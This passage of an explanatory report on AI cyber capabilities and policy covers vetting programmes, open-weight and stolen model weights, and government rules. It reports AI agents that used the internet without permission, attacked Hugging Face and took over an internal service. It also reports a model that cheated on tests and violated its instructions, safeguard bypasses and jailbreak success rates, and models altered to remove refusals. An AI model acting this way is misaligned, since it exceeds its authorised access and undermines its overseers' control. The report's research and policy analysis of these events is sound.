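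OpenAI has confirmed a technical problem in its identity checks. It removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts, apologised, and required the users to apply again under the current rules. OpenAI didn't mention any misuse in its notice, and some of the users may have been honest people who lost access because of its error.

### Who decides which defenders get help

Critics object that private companies are deciding who can defend themselves well. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity's "kingmakers". Tech Brew (2026) described the Mythos rollout as gatekeeping and noted that the Discord group had obtained the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did.

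OpenAI replied to this kind of criticism in April, writing that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Identity checks and published criteria give unknown applicants a better chance than an invitation list does. OpenAI also says that a commercial contract doesn't guarantee access.

But OpenAI's decisions involve a lot of judgement. It considers whether an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which a famous security company can show more easily than a small hotel. If an individual fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't overturn the result or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has become more selective as its models have improved, keeping individuals out of Red and requiring separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

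Anthropic has defended restricting Mythos as a temporary measure. In June it said it was working towards general access, which would have to wait for stronger safeguards. It has partly delivered on this with Fable and its published tiers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days with better evidence.

Both companies have a reasonable case for choosing who gets access to some extent, because releasing these models without safeguards would help thieves as well as defenders. Their replies are weaker on who should do the choosing. A refused applicant can apply again, but the same company makes the decision, and it has commercial interests and a reputation to protect. Giving clear reasons for each refusal and allowing an independent appeal would answer much of the criticism. But a developer would have to keep some reasons vague, because a detailed explanation could teach a thief how to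 pass the checks.

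## Published and stolen model weights

Trusted access works only while the developer runs the model and sees every request. If a thief uses Claude to attack a hotel, Anthropic can ban him halfway through, but a thief who runs a downloaded model on his own machine has no account, so the developer can't cut him off.

### Why a published model cannot be recalled

A developer publishes weights by posting the files online for anyone to copy. It can later delete its own files, but not other people's copies. OpenAI held every copy of the research model that attacked Hugging Face, so it could retire that model. Zhipu could not do the same with GLM 5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone alter the files and pass them on.

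Once a model's weights are published, its faults are as hard to withdraw as its dangerous skills. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM 5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks in Irregular's tests but violated its instructions in others. Zhipu can train a better-behaved successor, but anyone who has the GLM 5.3 weights can keep using them.

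The size of the files is a modest obstacle. GLM 5.3 has 320 billion weights, which take up about 320 gigabytes at one byte each. That is too much for an ordinary laptop, but a server with several data-centre chips can hold it, and people can rent such servers by the hour. The rental company could cut off a customer it caught hacking, but it usually knows much less about what its customers do than a developer that sees every request.

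### What Moonshot removed

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can't rely on its filters, which aren't included with the weights, or on the model's refusals, which other people can remove. Moonshot tried to leave some of the hacking skill out of the model.

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and training environments while keeping general coding skills. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company did not want its open weights to advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability.

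*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of how well its models exploit real software flaws. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cut in hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

The cut therefore lowered the score by 9.5 points, but the released model still scored 47.7 points higher than K3, which had come out 99 days earlier. Without the cut, the gain over those 99 days would have been 57.2 points, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of it. At that rate, 9.5 points is equal to about 16 days of progress. The real delay may be longer, because the last few points on a test are often the hardest to gain.

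The cut looks larger if one counts failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. This would matter much more to an attacker who needs to exploit one particular flaw than to a criminal who can move on to another hotel.

Moonshot also tested a rival open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which scored 85.7%. K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score without the cut but fell slightly below it with the cut, so criminals gained little that they could not already download. That is a reasonable aim for one developer, but it offers less protection each time a competitor publishes a stronger model.

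Removing data may have had so little effect partly because Moonshot started late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so removing the data probably left whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. The rest of the gain presumably came from general training. If Moonshot removed the material thoroughly, the result is some of the best evidence that hacking skill comes with coding skill. On a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5.

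Other people could also train the skill back into the model. The CTF-Dojo researchers improved a much smaller model with only 486 worked examples. But training a model of nearly three trillion weights takes far more computing power than running it, so removing the skill hinders a lone criminal more than a government.

All these figures come from Moonshot, and Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that outsiders could not check them before Moonshot released the weights. Anyone can now test the released version, but only Moonshot has the version that scored 90.5%, so outsiders still can't measure the effect of the cut.

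Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu deliberately trained GLM 5.3 to find vulnerabilities, then held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards and gave selected security partners access. In Anthropic's search of open-source software, maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, so Zhipu's partners had about enough time to get their first findings fixed.

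Zhipu's safeguards were weak even before anyone altered the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but anyone can download GLM 5.3 and repeat the test on it.

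### Models with their refusals removed

Hugging Face hosts thousands of models that people have modified not to refuse requests. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported more than 6,000 in May, up from about 600 in 2024. Such modifications used to take time and deep expertise, but they have recently become much easier.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July there were more than 6,500 models altered to remove refusals. Removing refusals doesn't make a weak model good at hacking, so this figure is not a count of hacking tools. But some of the altered models are strong. By 11 November, people could find an unrestricted version of a leading model whose weights had been public for about a week.

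Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that someone designed it for these purposes, so the company has to judge what a model is for. In early October it took down one model that its creator had marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that Hugging Face still hosted others advertised for the same purpose, and the company did not answer his questions about why it treated them differently. If the company relies on how people describe their models, an uploader could avoid removal by writing a blander description.

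Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that giving everyone a model with the safeguards already removed is different. The developer of one removal tool replied that a model without refusals simply answers questions, and that its users need not have bad intentions. Both points are fair. Taking such models down would mainly hinder people who lack the skill to alter a model, and that group is shrinking as the tools improve.

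### How often open and closed models comply

Open-weight models can be much more likely to help with attacks, even before anyone alters them. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe a test that their company, Scale AI, ran on six models in September. The test used 1,849 human-written requests covering eight kinds of attack and 20 ways of persuading a model to cooperate. A language model judged the answers and counted an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

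The worst performer, an open-weight model, gave violating answers to 44% of the requests (about 814). Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

An attacker could probably get at least as much from the open-weight model as its score indicates, because he could remove its remaining refusals. The closed models' scores are more stable, since their developers can block a method of persuasion once they notice it. The test used single messages, whereas real attackers can spread a job over a long conversation or give it to an agent. It also did not establish whether the violating answers would have worked in a real attack. Scale sells this kind of testing, so it benefits when companies worry about misuse.

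Oathout and colleagues also use the result to argue against excessive caution, because an attacker refused by a closed model can turn to a more permissive one.

### The case for publishing weights

Open-weight models can help defenders whom the vetting programmes leave out. An independent researcher can use one without belonging to an approved organisation, and a bank in a country where OpenAI does not offer Daybreak can test its own systems. Nobody has to wait for approval during an emergency, as Hugging Face found when it used an open-weight model to investigate a break-in at the company. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention.

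Published weights also make defenders less dependent on a few companies. A developer can change the terms of a closed model, raise its price or withdraw it, and a government can cut off foreign users. A hospital that has downloaded a model can use the same version for years and keep its records on its own machines.

Published weights also help researchers. The reviewers of the Hugging Face attack could not run OpenAI's research model after the company retired it. With a published model, they could have repeated the agents' work under different conditions. Epoch AI's warning about Firefox, which led Mozilla to fix a flaw, came from an experiment with open weights.

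In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM 5.3 in the month or more since its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and a victim may be unable to tell which model an attacker ran in private. The NCSC has also linked cheap open models to the recent rise in ordinary attacks.

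In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the greater danger is that criminals can run a fairly good model privately. He thinks no single task holds most criminal groups back, so they could gain a lot from an agent that helps with many tasks. A group that sends fake invoices, breaks into hotel networks and sells stolen records could use one model for all three jobs, and no developer could ban the group from using it.

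Publishing a model's weights does more good than harm when defenders can act on what the model finds and attackers already have something comparable. A model that is clearly better at hacking than anything else people can download fails the second condition. A hotel chain with no security staff would get little from such a model, while its attackers would get a better tool.

### How far open-weight models trail

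One way to measure the gap is to count the months between the release of a new open-weight model and that of the older closed model it matches. AISI did this for GLM 5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently found that GLM 5.2 matched the same closed model in hacking ability as it did in AISI's test of separate skills.

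| Open-weight model | Kind of test | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 (June 2026) | Separate hacking skills | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM 5.2 (June 2026) | Long attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |
| GLM 5.3 (August 2026) | Building browser exploits | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4 to 5 months |

The last row is based on Anthropic's test of known browser flaws. Blanco reports that GLM 5.3 built an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test covers only one kind of hacking, so GLM 5.3 may trail Mythos Preview by more in other kinds.

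Four to seven months is therefore a fair estimate of the gap when a leading open-weight model comes out. The gap has narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025. It seems to be wider for long attacks. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. GLM 5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The later steps were also harder, so the step counts understate how far behind K3 was.

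The gap also grows between releases. By early December, GLM 5.3 was still only about as good at building browser exploits as a model Anthropic had announced eight months earlier, and GPT-6.2 Astra had since broken into AISI's hardest network. K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the gap, but its developer, Moonshot, says the model is still behind the best closed models.

These months are the head start that defenders have for repairs, before criminals can download a model that finds the same flaws.

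### Who might steal weights

Theft could eliminate the gap, because the thief might take the world's strongest model. The model would also lack the preparation that a careful developer does before publishing weights. For example, someone who stole the weights of GPT-5.6-Cyber would hardly need to remove its refusals, because it has so few. Stolen weights may help only the thief, whereas both defenders and attackers can use published ones.

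Criminals could use stolen weights for attacks or sell them. A competitor might want the model's general abilities, and a spy agency might want both those and its hacking skill. The criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, although being able to use a model is less valuable than having a copy of its weights. Employees are also a risk. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres, not model weights.

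A model could also steal weights. The agents that took over one of OpenAI's internal services in July did not take any, but an agent with enough access to a system that holds weights could copy them.

Two early leaks came through people the developers had trusted with the weights. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. Vetting protects weights much less than it protects accounts, because one dishonest recipient can make the files public permanently. This is a strong reason for OpenAI and Anthropic to let approved users run their models without giving them the weights.

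### What developers protect against

No company promises to stop every thief. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and most other attackers. It did not aim to stop governments that specifically targeted the company, or some sophisticated insiders. Encryption, which OpenAI uses for Astra, protects stored copies of the weights. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the machines that serve customers need protection too.

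Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. This works because the files are so large. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, copying a model that size through a connection limited to 10 megabits per second would take about 26 days, giving the company that long to notice. A model the size of GLM 5.3 would take only three days. A thief could also compress the files to shorten the copy, or avoid the network by carrying out a disk.

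The most detailed outside assessment is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff, exploiting zero-days and breaking into buildings. They also described five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
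3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. the routine operations of the most capable states;
5. those states' highest-priority operations.

Nevo and colleagues concluded that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would take years and require help from governments. In 2025 Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended roughly the second level for models that could greatly help with severe cyberattacks. That is a low standard for a model that a spy agency might want, though a company can exceed it.

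These levels may also have become harder to reach since 2024, because a criminal group with a strong enough model no longer needs rare experts to find a zero-day. A company may now need better defences to keep out the same criminals. Developers can use their own strongest models to find the flaws first, but that does little against a bribed employee.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well a particular developer would protect its weights, because companies publish little about tests of their own security. The known incidents give mixed evidence. A Discord group used Mythos Preview for two weeks through a supplier, and OpenAI took days to discover what its own agents had done. But the weights apparently weren't taken in either case, which suggests that the companies guard them better than the systems around them.

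If the gap between open and closed models stays at four to seven months, someone who steals the best closed model gets it four to seven months before an equally capable open one is released. Most criminals can wait that long, but a government preparing to attack a rival's power grid might not want to. Governments are also the thieves that developers are least able to stop.

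## What governments can require

A government can make rules for every company in its territory, which no developer can do. Its six main tools are testing models before release, requiring licences, controlling exports, making developers pay for harm, requiring them to report incidents, and buying or building its own models.

### What each tool can stop

The tools differ in how well they work against copied weights, agents that leave their authorised targets, and users who lie about their purpose.

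| Tool | Copied weights | Straying agents | Dishonest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Little effect, unless testers also examine the developer's security | Can reveal a tendency to stray | Can reveal weak safeguards |
| Licences | Can require secure storage | Can require containment and monitoring | Can require identity checks |
| Export controls | Can forbid transfers abroad, but can't recall published weights | Little effect | Can cut off foreign users, honest or not |
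| Liability | Gives developers a reason to guard weights | Works well if the victim can trace the agent | Works only if the developer was at fault |
| Incident reports | Warn others after a theft | Warn others about the same behaviour | Help other developers recognise the same attackers |
| Buying or building models | Creates more copies to guard | Depends on the government's own controls | Helps public defenders keep up with attackers |

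A licence could address all three problems, because a government can attach conditions to it. It is also the most intrusive tool, since it lets the government block a product that has harmed nobody.

How well a rule works depends largely on when it applies. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on a research model that OpenAI never released, so a test or licence required only at release would not have stopped them. A duty to report near misses might have helped, because an OpenAI team had seen an agent using the internet without permission about six weeks before the attack.

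Liability works best when the victim knows whom to sue. If the hotel's rented agent broke into the payment provider, the provider could trace the attack to the hotel and the developer, although those two might blame each other. When a criminal attacks with a downloaded model, the victim may never learn which model it was. Liability also provides compensation only after the harm, and few developers could pay for a ruined power grid.

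### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals mainly with models' hacking ability. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the full text. The order requires the National Security Agency (NSA) and several other agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive US systems, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

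A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The public may wait longer than 30 days because the partners get access first.

The order also creates a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find vulnerabilities, confirm them and coordinate repairs. It directs prosecutors to prioritize hacking that involves AI, and directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. It adds that a voluntary scheme does not cover developers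 that decline to take part.

An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Lawfare reports that the White House cancelled that draft's signing about three hours beforehand. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. The version Trump signed states that nothing in its section on new models authorises a mandatory licence.

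Even a 30-day review could hurt defenders. Leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months, so keeping a model from all defenders for a month would use up between a seventh and a quarter of their head start. The delay is worthwhile if testers find a serious weakness in that time.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

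The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the decision to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, demonstrated an exploit. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* cites a Reuters report that the government wanted assurance that nobody would use the model to harm US citizens.

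Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would practically stop new releases. Several cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the measure.

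Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. Officials may also have feared that a small bypass found within days of launch was an early sign of a larger one. They could not yet rely on the testing process in the June order, which was not due until August. But the directive was poorly matched to the problem because it sorted users by nationality. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, and honest foreign hospitals would have lost access.

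Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

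Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to report serious bypasses quickly. The government's own order had left this kind of early access voluntary.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would get the model at first. OpenAI told the government who the partners were.

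Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration was still working out how to test new models at the time. Axios reports that the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

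OpenAI complied but wrote that this should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and others. On 8 July, after the restriction had lasted about 12 days, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner had set out the argument in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It goes roughly as follows:

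1. The administration sets the standards that powerful models must meet.
2. It influences who gets them early and when companies release them to everyone.
3. Companies saw in June that it was prepared to force a model off the market.
4. They will therefore treat its requests as orders, whatever the executive order calls them.

Conner's think tank is on the left, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which is on the right, also describes the order as an involuntary licensing regime and cites the same two cases in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

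The best reply is the scholar J. Benton Heath's legal argument, published in Just Security in June, that the order creates no licence and could not lawfully do so without a statute. If officials tried to impose one anyway, the courts would quickly stop them. A company that releases a product without a required licence breaks the law, whereas OpenAI could have refused the request and launched GPT-5.6 on schedule. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary. In a post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House also denied that it was overseeing AI models, saying that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

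The order created no general licence requirement, but the June directive imposed a narrower one. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that it required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the two models to any foreign person. It is debatable whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it, but Anthropic obeyed at once instead of waiting for a court to decide. A company that could lose its main product for weeks has a strong reason to agree to a nominally voluntary request.

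Conner's description therefore fits June and early July well. Two cases from one month are too few to show how the government treats every new model, and Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Even so, companies bear some of the burdens of licensing without the usual protections, such as published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

### A framework that few people have read

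The administration finished its framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not published the text. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to see the framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but at the end of October the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

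Outsiders therefore don't know which models the framework covers or, as Conner points out, whether a developer that joins may still share its models with foreign governments. Conner also imagines an administration secretly choosing its own political party as a trusted partner before an election, or holding back one company's model while letting a rival in which the president had invested release its own. There is no evidence that either has happened, but a secret procedure would make it hard to find out.

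The government has a good reason to keep its test questions secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model on them and make the scores meaningless. That reason doesn't justify hiding who makes the decisions, how long they take and how a company can challenge them.

Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that have read the framework are large, and that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer can't prepare for rules it hasn't seen. A coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

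### Rules in Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act already imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. The developer must test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, and must assess and reduce serious risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Together these duties cover all three kinds of escape, and they also apply to open-weight models.

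The Act does not limit a model's hacking skill. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to examine four risks, including help with cyberattacks. The European Commission can fine developers and require them to withdraw a model.

The Act covers only models that developers put on the European market, so it may not reach one that a company shares only with selected partners elsewhere. It also doesn't apply to systems that governments use solely for defence or national security. The Commission got access to Mythos by agreement. PPC Land reports that the Commission confirmed a deal with Anthropic on 1 June, nearly two months after the company announced Mythos Preview.

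Britain relies more on expertise than on compulsion. AISI tests models with their developers' cooperation, and it helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Developers get skilled testing and have little reason to hide problems from a body that can't punish them, but they can stop cooperating. An American order could also interrupt the arrangement. The June directive, read literally, barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5, including AISI's British staff.

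China requires companies to register AI products before offering them to the public there. An opinion article from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that registration has become a licence that lets the state veto which products people can use and what those products can output. That concern is mostly about content. Registration did not stop Zhipu from publishing GLM 5.3 for anyone to download.

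A Chinese rule from 2021 requires makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The rule covers flaws found by models as well as by people, so better models could give the Chinese state early knowledge of many more unrepaired flaws.

### States that restrict the models and want them

Governments disclose little about how they use AI to hack. The best-documented cases are the state-linked spying campaigns by Chinese and Russian-speaking groups that Anthropic found among its users.

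The clearest public American document is a presidential memorandum of 5 June, known as NSPM-11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The memorandum doesn't publicly specify how much the models will be used for attack and how much for defence. A week later, the US government issued the directive that led Anthropic to shut off two of those models.

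The government, as a customer, was already in a dispute with Anthropic. According to Conner, the administration had been fighting in court since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Even if the June directive had nothing to do with that dispute, a developer negotiating a defence contract now has to consider that the government can also restrict its products.

The NSA has its own conflict of interest, because it decides which models are dangerous enough to count as covered and also breaks into foreign systems, a job for which such models would be very useful. The June order calls for limits on how the government may use models that developers submit, but the framework is secret, so nobody outside can check those limits. Testing also creates another target for theft. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems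 could attract attackers.

If a government agency's model discovers a zero-day flaw in a hotel's booking software, the agency can report the flaw or keep it secret to spy on a foreign guest. Keeping it secret leaves every other hotel that uses the software exposed. Secrecy was easier to defend when rediscovery was rare, and it becomes riskier the more often models find the same flaws.

Governments still have reason to use the models. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that agencies need a practical way to buy the best ones so they can protect public systems before adversaries attack them. Using a model to repair government software creates much less conflict than using it to collect zero-days.

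### Proposals for binding rules

Many critics of the American system want stronger rules that are made in public. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the June order contains most of what a workable system needs but should have been mandatory.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their bill would require developers to submit models to the Department of Energy before release if training used more than a set amount of computing power. Computing power is easy to measure but a rough guide to hacking skill. A developer can fine-tune a model for security work with a small fraction of the computing power used to train the original, so such a rule should also cover later versions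 of the same model.

The attack on Hugging Face led to another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, within days of OpenAI's admission. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to build the means to do so and report incidents. This would help against a straying agent on a developer's own servers if somebody noticed it, but the developer could not shut down a stolen copy on a thief's machine.

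Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier models. Rules that covered only deployment could miss cases like OpenAI's unreleased research model. The bill would also replace parts of state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which could leave a gap if a court later struck down the federal duties.

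LawAI, a legal research group, considers companies' voluntary reports insufficient. It wants mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more information about how companies use models internally. These measures would have addressed one weakness of the outside review of the July attack, which was that OpenAI chose the dates the reviewers could examine.

Conner proposes giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process based on technical facts. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses. The scale has four criteria:

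- how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack;
- how easily others could learn of it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the bypass that led to the June directive would have scored low on the first criterion. A shared scale could keep officials from overreacting to minor problems. But the companies drafting it would benefit from lenient scores, so a government should check the scores independently.

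### Open weights and foreign developers

Requiring a licence to publish weights would raise constitutional problems in the United States. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licence anyway. These could include clear standards, quick decisions, access to a court and a requirement that the government justify each refusal.

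American law has little power over Zhipu or Moonshot. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Governments could intervene with companies that host the model files or rent out computers, although a criminal with his own server needs neither.

Lawfare treats America's controls on advanced chips as a warning. The controls did not give the United States a lasting lead over China. Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users with many models, in late 2024. In 2026, they made up about 61% of usage among its top models. Those figures measure popularity on one service, and price may explain much of the growth. But each time Washington cuts off an American model, foreign customers have another reason to switch. Tech Policy Press expects few foreign businesses to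 rely heavily on models that the US government can cut off overnight, and few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify them.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that attention to frontier models may distract governments from basic security, such as proper login controls. Governments can improve basic security without foreign developers' cooperation. But to influence what the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot publish next, they would need Beijing to impose rules or agree to a deal.
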